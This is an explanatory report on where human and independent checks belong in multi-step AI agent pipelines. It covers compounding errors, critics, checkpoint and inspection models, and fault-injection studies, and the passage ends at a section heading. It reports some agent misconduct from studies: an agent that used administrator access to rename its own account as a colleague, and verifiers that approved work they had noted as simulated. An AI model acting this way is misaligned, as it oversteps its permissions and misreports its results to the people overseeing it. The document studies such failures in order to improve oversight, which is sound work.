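# Where to Place Human and Independent Review in Multi-Step AI Agent Pipelines

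## What a self-checking agent pipeline is and where review can enter it

An AI agent is a language model that works through several steps towards a goal, using tools such as web search or program code. A pipeline is the ordered series of steps that one or more agents take to get from a task to a delivered result or action. A hand-off is where the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Many agents also check their own answers by rereading them or gathering further information.

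Earlier retrieval systems fetched a fixed set of documents for each question, and the model wrote its answer from them. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), reserves the word "agentic" for systems in which the model chooses when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Such an agent can go back for a second source. It also chooses which of its own claims to check and what counts as confirmation, so a person or an independent checker may need to inspect the work before later steps rely on it.

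### An invented example

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for the 2025 cost of sales of Northmere, an imaginary manufacturer. Cost of sales is what a firm spends directly on the goods it sells. The agent opens Northmere's annual filing, finds the income statement and writes in a draft report that cost of sales was $412 million. It then searches again to check the figure and finds $389 million on a financial data site. The agent compares the two numbers, changes the figure in the report to $389 million and files the report in the analyst's records, where a valuation program reads it overnight.

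The first figure for Northmere's 2024 cost of sales, $389 million, was right. The data site had not yet updated its page, so the agent's check introduced an error into a correct report.

### Seven stages

The work in this example falls into seven stages. This division is this report's synthesis, made for explanation, and published schemes divide the work differently. For example, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight phases, from fixing the scope of a task to auditing it afterwards. The table gives one possible error for each of the seven stages.

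| Stage | An error that can arise | What a reviewer would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent sets out to find total operating costs, a broader item than cost of sales | The analyst's request beside the plan |
| First output | The agent copies the number from the 2024 column | The income statement with its column headings |
| Choice of claims to check | The agent rechecks the firm's address and leaves the cost figure alone | Every claim in the draft, with a mark on those the agent tested |
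| Retrieval of new data | The search brings back three pages that all copied one data vendor | The search terms, the results and the provenance of each page, meaning the record of where its data came from |
| Evidence admission | The agent lets a 2024 figure count against a 2025 figure | The retrieved page itself, with its date and reporting period |
| Comparison and revision | The agent changes the cost figure but not the profit margin that depends on it | Both versions of the report, and the numbers that depend on the changed one |
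| Release or action | The agent overwrites a report that the analyst had already approved | The exact action and its target, before it takes effect |

Evidence admission, the decision to let a newly retrieved item count for or against an earlier claim, is the easiest of these to overlook because an agent may have no separate step for it. In the basic update rule that Mishra and colleagues use to describe agentic systems, a search result enters the agent's working memory as soon as it arrives, so every result is admitted automatically unless a designer adds a filter.

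The right-hand column matters because the same visible failure can require different inspections. Wang and colleagues took 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections and traced each failure to the step where the error entered. In 44 of the runs, a verifier had approved something wrong. The underlying errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabricated facts or results, 6 garbled hand-offs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. A verifier that looked up the source of each claim might have caught the fabrications, but it could not have caught a defective brief, because an answer to the wrong question may still have good sources.

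Errors also entered early in these runs, at a median of 18% of the way through in the larger of the two collections. A language model traced the errors to their starting points, and the study reports no human check of its labels. People had already marked a decisive mistake in 88 runs, and in 59% of those the model's starting point was within one step of theirs, which gives the labels some outside support.

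### Why errors accumulate

If the agent copies the wrong column at the start, the search, the comparison and the revision all begin from a wrong number, and each can add errors of its own. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) uses this calculation to argue for checking inside a chain of steps. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one.

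Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the sum around. If each step is right with probability *p*, the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to *s* is

H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

The chance of a flawless run falls below one half at the 14th step when *p* is 0.95 and at the 69th when *p* is 0.99, so a small increase in *p* allows a much longer task.

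Neither assumption holds up well. To test independence, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Earlier errors therefore make later ones more likely in some systems, but probably less so in the reasoning models now in common use.

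The second assumption is too pessimistic, though only slightly for weak models. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of multi-turn tasks. According to a stronger model acting as judge, the agent later repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps, and it repaired every error in about 14% of the runs that contained one. How many runs survive can depend heavily on whether somebody notices errors and fixes them. In an illustration with made-up inputs, Wang and colleagues give an agent a 3% chance of slipping into error at each step and, once in error, a 5% chance per step of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% when an error has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step.

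*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that has not been confirmed empirically. It interprets the evidence as showing that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict. The 60% figure is therefore a reason to inspect work before the end of a run, but it is a poor forecast of how often any particular agent will fail.

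### Where review can enter

Review can enter before work starts, when the reviewer checks the request, the definition of the figure, the sources the agent may use and the actions it may take. For Northmere this takes a minute, and no work depends on a mistake yet. In 13 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues traced, the fault was already present at this point. In ten of those, a managing agent had passed its team a garbled or substituted task, so the team answered the wrong question. Review at this point cannot catch errors made later, such as a misread column.

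At hand-offs, the reviewer inspects one step's output, such as the draft with the $412 million figure or the list of claims the agent proposes to check, before the next step uses it. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) propose a separate verifier for each level of a task: the whole request, its division into subtasks, and the single step. A rejection then shows which level introduced the fault, and the agent redoes only that part.

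At evidence admission, a reviewer checks whether a new item may count as evidence. Asking whether the data site's page covered 2025 would have saved the Northmere report. The opposite failure, in which agents don't act on good evidence, also seems to be common. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found something in the record, before the final failure, that contradicted the error. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on regardless. For example, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

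A reviewer placed before an action sees what the agent is about to change in the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply through the remaining 81 turns. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account name. A completion gate also belongs near this point. When the agent tries to finish, the gate reopens its work for another check. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares this gate with other layers, from reminders during the work to a separate critic.

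After a run ends, a reviewer can read its trace, which records the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons. This comes too late for the overnight valuation of Northmere, but it can uncover faults that are not visible in any single run. Wang and colleagues ran a plain text search over 184 stored failures and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the people who had labelled the failures blamed a different agent, mostly the one that browsed the web.

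### Who reviews

A deterministic check, a critic, or a person can review an agent's work. A deterministic check is ordinary code with no model judgment, such as a test or a number match. A critic is a separate model that examines the work and returns findings for the agent to act on.

A check written in code takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it catches only the errors its author thought to specify. A check that the reported figure appears somewhere in Northmere's filing would pass both $412 million and $389 million, because the filing prints the figures for two years side by side. A check tied to the right row and column would reject $389 million. Afoud and Wu tried a small version of their design on questions that need four linked facts, and deterministic checks produced eight of the nine corrections they observed. The pilot covered 47 runs on five questions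 with one small model, so its results are suggestive at most.

A critic can handle questions that are hard to settle with a fixed rule, such as whether "operating costs" on a web page means the same as "cost of sales" in the filing. But its findings may be wrong, and the agent may ignore them. Afoud and Wu therefore want a controller outside the model to enforce each rejection, whatever the agent argues.

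The analyst knows what the report is for and can refuse to release it. People are slow and expensive by comparison, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In the annotations by Wang and colleagues, human review could have addressed 31 of the 95 failures but was never the most direct remedy. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have addressed 70. These are judgments about stored records, and nobody reran the agents with the reviewers in place.

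### Three senses of independence

Reviewers can be independent of the maker in three ways, and a design that has one may lack the others.

A reviewer has a separate context if it cannot see the conversation in which the agent produced the work. The rationale is that a model tends to repeat its earlier reasoning when it can see it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text and had a model look for them. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that were found. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse, while a second review in that session scored 21.7%. These results are stronger evidence against reviewing twice in the same session than for using a fresh one.

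A separate model can do the reviewing, ideally one with different weaknesses. Dastidar, whose firm sells an agent that checks and corrects its work in a loop, reports that a small specialist verifier rescued 6 of 400 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 2 when the model that had written the spreadsheets did the verifying. This was a preliminary test of the firm's own product, and the counts are very small. Two different models may also share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. If that trend has continued, a second strong model is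 a less independent reviewer than it appears.

With separate evidence, the reviewer works from information that the maker did not supply. A critic from another developer, in a fresh session, would still approve $389 million if it could read only the data site's page, and the analyst would too if the agent passed on only a summary with a link to that page. Somebody has to open the filing again to check the figure. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a comparison of correction methods, found steadier gains when models consulted outside resources than when they relied on what they already had. Separate evidence is probably the most important of the three senses for factual work like the Northmere report, though the new evidence also needs checking.

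### History: the self-correction methods of 2023

Three methods have a model review and revise its own answers. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks but hardly changed on mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback identified no errors in 94% of cases. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) adds tools such as a search engine and a code interpreter. On questions that draw on several documents, ChatGPT's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 42.8 to 52.9 with search, but only to 46.1 when the model had to supply its own evidence. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) uses no tools. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers those questions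 and revises. On tasks such as listing politicians born in a given city, the share of correct names rose from 17% to 29% when the model could see its draft while answering the test questions, and to between 32% and 36% when it could not. The lists also became shorter and lost some correct names.

In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often made their answers worse when they tried to correct them without outside feedback. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems on its first attempt, 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. On the same kind of problem, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Some of the gains in earlier studies arose because the researchers used the answer key to stop the process once an answer was correct,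 which is impossible when the answer is unknown.

The 2023 finding no longer holds in every case. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found gains from unaided self-correction, especially where answers are easy to check. On logic problems with explicit constraints, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On harder sets of reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that share reached 13.25% for one model. Later work has shifted from whether to check an agent's output to where in the pipeline to check it and who should do so.

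## Mathematical models of where to place checks

A check takes time even when it finds nothing, but an undetected error does more damage the longer later steps build on it. Models of check placement balance the time spent on checks against this damage. Engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed, first for factories and then for computers, and the model for agents described below has much the same structure.

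### Inspection on a production line

Each stage of a production line can introduce a defect. In the 1960s, operations researchers studied where on the line a factory should place inspectors and how many items each should examine. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) showed that the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item at a given point or none, as Trippi (1968) explains in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*. Roughly, this is because costs rise in proportion to the number of items and the items look alike before inspection, so if inspecting one saves money, inspecting all of them does too.

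White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* treats choosing inspection points as a search for the shortest route on a map. Every possible inspection point has a link to every later one, and the length of a link is the cost of running the line from one inspection to the next. The cheapest plan is the shortest route from start to finish. The method works when the cost of a test depends only on its own position and that of the previous test, an assumption that *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes* states explicitly.

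Trippi worked through an imaginary line with 48 identical stages. Each stage ruined 2% of the items and gave 5% a repairable defect. A repair cost $2 and a defective item that left the factory cost $20. These are the total quality costs for a batch of 1,000 items, with the stations in their best positions or spread about evenly:

| Inspection stations | Total quality cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $19,386 |
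| 1, at the end | $4,548 |
| 2 | $3,775 |
| 4 (the best number) | $3,580 |
| 8 | $3,662 |

The final inspection accounts for most of the saving. The other three stations save another $968, mainly because workers stop adding parts to items that are already ruined. Using twice the best number of stations costs about 2% more, while using half costs about 5% more, so in this example it is safer to have too many. Exact positions hardly matter, as the four arrangements of six stations that Trippi tried differed in cost by less than 0.1%.

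The position of checks matters more when the stages differ. Trippi changed the example so that each stage cost more than the one before. The best plan then had 18 stations, with wider gaps at the start of the line and narrower ones towards the end, where wasted work was most expensive. For a similar reason, it would make sense to check an agent more often late in a run if its last steps are long searches or heavy computations.

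Several assumptions limit what agent designers can take from this work. Trippi's model assumes that inspectors never miss a defect. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, by Eppen and Hurst (1974), allows for imperfect inspection. The best policy at each stage then usually still has one range of conditions in which to inspect and one in which not to, though not always. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) criticises the traditional models for ignoring the extra load on inspectors and repairers, who can become bottlenecks. This load would also matter to an analyst with forty agent reports waiting for approval.

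Trippi expected data collection to be the hardest part in practice, because few factories would have recorded the defect rate of each stage. A factory at least makes the same item thousands of times, whereas an agent may do a task only once, so its error rates have to be estimated from similar tasks.

### Saved states in computing

If a long computation crashes, it has to restart from the beginning unless the program has saved a copy of its state. Computer scientists call this copy a checkpoint, although saving it doesn't involve inspecting the work. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a crash.

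The standard rule comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, a two-page note of 1974. Let *C* be the time it takes to save, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. Saving adds *C*/*T* to each minute of work. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and wastes *T*/2, which adds *T*/(2*M*) per minute. The total, *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*), is smallest when its two parts are equal:

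T = √(2 × C × M).

If a save takes 2 minutes and a failure occurs every 100 minutes on average, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 100) = 20 minutes. Saves and repeated work then add about 10% each to the running time. An interval of 10 or 40 minutes raises the total overhead from 20% to 25%, so a rough estimate is good enough. Young derived the rule more formally by treating failures as random events and dropping small terms. For an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed a little more than once every 15 hours, he got an interval of about 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years.

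Young assumes that somebody notices a failure almost as soon as it happens. That is reasonable for a crash, but a wrong intermediate claim gives no signal. When the agent in the Northmere example replaces $412 million with $389 million, it keeps working and every later step appears normal. A state saved after the mistake also contains the mistake, so restoring it would not help.

A version of this problem occurs in computing when a fault corrupts data without stopping the program. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, point out that saving is not enough to deal with these silent errors, because something must also detect them. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, therefore add a verification before each save.

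If a silent error comes to light only at the next check, and the program then repeats everything since the last good state, the error wastes the whole interval instead of half of it. The overhead in the sum above becomes *C*/*T* + *T*/*M*, where *C* now covers both checking and saving, and the best interval is √(*C* × *M*). With the same numbers, that is about 14 minutes, so checks should be more frequent when errors are silent.

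Even this version assumes that a check catches every error. In *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017) include verifications that are only partly accurate. Human reviewers and critics are also only partly accurate. Their usefulness depends on their escape probability, the chance that they miss an error present at a checkpoint. Researchers can measure this probability by planting errors.

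### How users look for an agent's mistakes

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model of when to check an AI agent's work. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing *Overcooked*, a cooking game. The agents were commercial or open products, including Manus and ChatGPT Agent. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four.

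Most participants followed the same cycle. They first checked whether the result matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to change, and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

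A common error was a mismatch between the actions the agent listed and those it took. In one run the log recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A reviewer who read only the log would have approved it.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to interrupt the agent did not help much, because they did not know when to look. The cycle had exceptions. Two experienced *Overcooked* players jumped straight to the important moments, and in two invoice trials people preferred to fix the spreadsheet themselves. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. A sample of eight people can suggest a pattern for a model, but it is too small to establish how common that pattern is.

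### The model of Zhou and colleagues

The model covers a task with *N* steps. After each step the run is either correct, meaning that every step so far was right, or incorrect. If the run is correct before step *m*, it stays correct after that step with probability *p*ₘ. An incorrect run stays incorrect until the user steps in. The system cannot observe which state the run is in. Its only information is that everything up to the last point the user verified is right.

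Before each step, the system either lets the agent continue or asks the user to verify the work. No check is needed before the first step, but one is required after the last. The aim is to finish the task correctly while minimizing the user's expected time, including time spent waiting for the agent to redo work.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

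T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)],

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j* at which the first error might have occurred.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| confirm(j) | Time to judge whether the work is right after step *j* |
| P(i, j) | Chance that all steps from *i*+1 to *j* are right, found by multiplying their success rates |
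| V(j) | Least expected time from a verified step *j* to the end of the task |
| F(i, m) | Chance that step *m* is the first wrong one: every step since the last check before *m* is right and *m* fails |
| diagnose(i+1 to m) | Time to inspect the steps one by one until the user reaches the first wrong one |
| correct(m) | Time to tell the agent what went wrong |
| redo(m to j) | Time for the agent to repeat the work from the wrong step to the check |
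| V(m−1) | Least expected time from the last step now known to be right |

The last term is included because a corrected step can fail again. The equation leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under every schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop the correction time when they look for the best schedule, because the user has to correct each error no matter when the check takes place.

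The program solves the equation backwards. After the last step and its check, no more of the user's time is needed, so V(N) = 0. The program then finds the best plan when only the final step is left, then when two steps are left, and so on back to the start. At each point it tries every possible next check and keeps the one that takes the least total time. White's shortest-route method works the same way, but it minimizes factory costs instead of the user's time.

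### A worked example

Take a task with two steps that each succeed with probability *p*. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

If the user checks after each step, a single step costs one unit to confirm. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the user spends one unit inspecting it, waits one unit while the agent redoes it, and is then back where they started. The expected time *x* for one step is therefore

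x = 1 + (1 − p)(2 + x), which gives x = (3 − 2p)/p.

Two steps cost 2*x*. At *p* = 0.85, *x* is about 1.53 and the total is about 3.06.

If the user checks only at the end, the expected time *y* is

y = 1 + (1 − p)(3 + y) + p(1 − p)(3 + x).

The first bracket covers an error in step one, which leaves one step to inspect, two to redo, and the whole task to confirm. The second covers an error in step two, which leaves two steps to inspect and only step two to redo and confirm. At *p* = 0.85, *y* is about 2.39.

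| Success rate per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| 0.85 | 2.39 | 3.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.08 | 2.06 |

The two schedules take the user the same amount of time when *p* is about 0.62. When *p* is higher, the extra check usually confirms work that was already right. When *p* is lower, skipping the check means the user spends too much time searching for errors and waiting for steps to be repeated.

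The backward method works the same way for longer tasks. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, again with every cost equal to one. Once the user has verified the first two steps, a single check at the end costs 3.22 units, compared with 3.72 if the user also checks after step three. From the start, the lowest total cost is 7.51 units, with the first check after step two. The equation therefore places checks after steps two and five. The schedule in the paper's figure has more checks, so the printed equation does not reproduce it.

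### What changes the schedule

Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate in a 16-step image-editing task. Confirming took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 seconds and redoing one took 10 seconds. At success rates of 0.70 or below, the best plan had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly as the rate rose above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the final check remained.

A version of Young's rule explains much of this. When errors are rare, the user repeats and inspects about half of an interval for each error, because the work before the first wrong step is still good. The best number of steps between checks is then roughly

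√(2 × confirmation time / (error rate × time to inspect and redo one step)).

For the image-editing task, this gives a check about every 4 steps at a success rate of 0.91 and about every 12 at 0.99. Cutting the error rate to a quarter only doubles the interval, so the number of checks falls as agents improve, but more slowly than the error rate.

The accuracies that Zhou and colleagues cite are out of date. They are for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which completed 30% to 60% of long tasks on several benchmarks, and several generations of models have followed. The equation does not depend on these figures, but a designer should measure the current agent's success rates on similar work. A more accurate agent moves the schedule towards a single check at the end.

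Overall accuracy can hide a weak part of the task. In another simulation, four steps in the middle of a 16-step task succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the steps before them and 95% for those after. The best schedule placed more checks among the four weak steps. For the Northmere report, this would favour a check where the agent reads the figure from the filing or admits new evidence, if it fails most often at those steps.

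### What the model assumes

The model works only when an output is clearly right or wrong. A cost figure meets this condition, but a choice of hotel does not always. In the first study, the agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and people could not say whether that was an error.

The model also assumes that the user recognises an error on seeing it, so after a check it treats all earlier steps as correct. If the user has missed an error, a later search starts after the original mistake and cannot find it. People do miss errors, so a schedule that is efficient in the model may release wrong work in practice.

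In the mathematical model, the agent never repairs its own mistakes. In practice some agents do, including the small AI model tested in *ReflectPO*. Delaying a check does less harm when the agent can repair its own mistakes, so the mathematical model probably leads to somewhat too many checks for agents that do this well.

The model of Zhou and colleagues counts only time, which may be its most serious limitation. A wrong figure in a draft and a deleted file count the same if they take equally long to redo, and some actions cannot be undone. Trippi's factory model charges separately for defects that reach a customer, but this model does not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include money and risk, and could require a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Without that change, a very accurate agent would get only a final check, even if one of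 its earlier steps sent a payment.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants came from a university community, and each tried both schedules in three domains: shopping, image editing and *Overcooked*. The agents were simulated, with fixed speeds and planted errors modelled on the failures of real agents. The error was in the same position in both trials of a pair, so chance differences between agent runs could not affect the comparison.

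Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with only a final check. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for *Overcooked* and 7% for image editing. Users spent more time confirming, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred the final check.

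Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Early errors may be common in practice, as they were in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

The 13.54% is the saving when a run contains an error, because every paired trial contained one. Participants also did one trial without an error, but not under both schedules. Based on the success rates used to set the schedules, about a third of runs would have no errors, and intermediate checks would probably only add time to those runs. A more accurate agent would have more of these runs, so the average saving would be smaller or might disappear.

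The participants spent about 78% of the measured time waiting for the agent, with nothing else to do. A user who does other work while waiting gains less from a shorter wait and may lose more from each interruption.

The experiment also doesn't show that the exact schedule matters, because nobody tested a simpler one, such as a check after every fourth step. Zhou and colleagues simulated random placement, with 5,000 runs for each frequency. Random placement at the best frequency was only slightly slower than their schedule, which agrees with Trippi's result for identical stages. Choosing roughly the right number of checks seems to bring most of the benefit when all steps are equally risky.

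### Which results to check when agents vote

Lindsay and Bishop's rule of inspecting everything or nothing applies to items that look alike before inspection, but agents' results often differ in ways a designer can use to choose which ones to review. If several agents answer the same question, for example, the designer can see how many agree. It seems natural to send close votes to a reviewer and accept large majorities.

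Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when selective verification works. Nine agents vote yes or no on each case. In 90% of cases, each agent is wrong with probability 20%, independently of the others. In the remaining 10%, a shared failure, such as relying on the same misleading source, makes each agent wrong with probability 80%. A verifier can replace the majority's verdict with its own, which is wrong 2% of the time. The votes are synthetic. The study calculates the probability of every possible set of votes and doesn't run a language model.

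Without checks, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. If the verifier checks every case decided 5–4 or 6–3, about 26% of the total, the error rate falls to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.06%.

The result reverses if the shared failure is more misleading, so that each agent is wrong with probability 90% when it occurs. Checking close votes then leaves 9.98% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.41% for random checks. Krishnamaneni and Kurni's formulas give the share of majority verdicts that are wrong for each possible vote:

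| Vote | Wrong verdicts, 80% error in a shared failure | Wrong verdicts, 90% error in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the right-hand column, a unanimous vote is less reliable than a 5–4 vote. Nine independent agents that are each right 80% of the time are all right in only about 13% of ordinary cases (0.8⁹). Nine agents that share a very misleading source are all wrong about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Ordinary cases are nine times as common as shared failures, but shared failures produce unanimity so much more often that they account for almost a quarter of all unanimous votes.

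The same thing could happen with Northmere. If nine agents look up the cost of sales on the data site that still shows the 2024 figure, they may all report $389 million because they read the same outdated page. Evidence admission includes deciding how much weight copied sources deserve.

A better rule is to check first wherever a check removes the most expected error. When the shared failure is very misleading, this means checking unanimous votes first and 5–4 votes next. With the same number of checks as before, the error rate falls to 6.73%.

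Another reason to give the verifier separate evidence is that it must not share the agents' failure. With the milder failure, if the verifier is always wrong when the agents share a bad source, checking every case leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than with no checks.

The calculation assumes yes-or-no questions, equally skilled agents and checks that all cost the same. It also assumes that the frequency and severity of shared failures are known, which they are not in a working system. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend recording which sources the agents share and using cases with known answers to estimate error rates for every size of majority. A team that reviews only close votes cannot learn how often its unanimous votes are wrong.

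## Experiments that plant errors at different stages

Researchers plant errors, a method called fault injection, to measure how often reviewers miss them and how much harm the missed ones do. They alter one intermediate output, let the rest of the pipeline run, and compare the result with an unaltered run. For Northmere, a researcher would change the correct $412 million in the draft to $389 million, let the agent finish, and check the filed report for the wrong figure or a profit margin based on it.

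### What planted errors can show

If two runs differ only in the planted error, that error caused any difference between their results. Language models rarely produce the same output twice, so researchers have to control for chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares each altered run with a clean run of the same task. Other studies reduce the randomness of the model's output by setting its temperature to zero.

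A planted error should also resemble a real one. *From Logs to Faults* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, introduces errors while they are running. It might add a wrong year to a search query or drop a date from it. Later steps then retrieve different documents, as they would after a real mistake.

Fault injection can measure how much harm an error does at a given point in a pipeline, but not how often agents make that error. *From Logs to Faults* found that planted errors sometimes had no visible effect, and it prioritized runs in which judges had confirmed a fault when choosing its final 480. That selection makes sense for testing tools that locate faults, but it would overstate how often faults matter.

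Some stages are hard to test by planting errors. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) plants faults in requests for action, tool results and evidence passed to a verifier, but not in the initial task message, because a fault there can prevent the run from starting. Yet some of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced began before any work had started.

### The Hallucination Snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a pipeline of four agents that writes financial reports. A Researcher copies figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a Writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's output, so only the Researcher works from the filings.

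The tasks were 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public collection of questions and known answers about company filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

Two detectors then examined each agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious figures without access to the known answers. A deterministic check compared the numbers with the known answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's unaltered output. The table shows the share of the 346 alterations that each detector found.

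| Output examined | GPT-4o | Number match | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar's explanation is that each step makes the error harder to recognize. A wrong cost figure produces a wrong growth rate, which is then written up as a sentence about rising costs. A reader who sees only that sentence cannot easily work back to the original number.

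A simpler explanation for part of the decline may be that the Writer left out some of the altered numbers, so no detector could find them in its text. In a later experiment with the same four roles and a different model, about a third of the altered numbers had disappeared by that point without any checks. Some of the 82 alterations that neither detector found in the final output may therefore have been absent from it, although Singh and Pawar describe them as having survived undetected.

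The later experiment, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested where to put the check. One version of the pipeline had no checks, one had a number-matching check after the last agent, and one had the same check at each of the three hand-offs. When a hand-off check found a wrong number, it attached a correction for the next agent to use.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
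| Altered numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check at the first hand-off caught 75.4% of the alterations, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all, and advise designers to prioritize the first hand-off.

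Reports scored 3.93 for quality with the hand-off checks, compared with 4.44 with the end check. Singh and Pawar attribute most of this difference to incomplete corrections. In 87 of the 266 cases in which a check caught an altered number, the wrong figure was removed but the next agent didn't use the right one, which left a gap in the report. The checks themselves were accurate, with only one false alarm. Because the score measured internal consistency, a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than a correct report with a gap.

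It is uncertain how much the hand-off checks lowered report scores. The end check could not change a report, so reports from that pipeline should have scored about the same as those from the pipeline without checks. But their scores differed by 0.28, which suggests that much of the 0.51 drop could be chance. Compared with no checks, the hand-off checks lowered scores by 0.23 points.

### How far the result supports early checks

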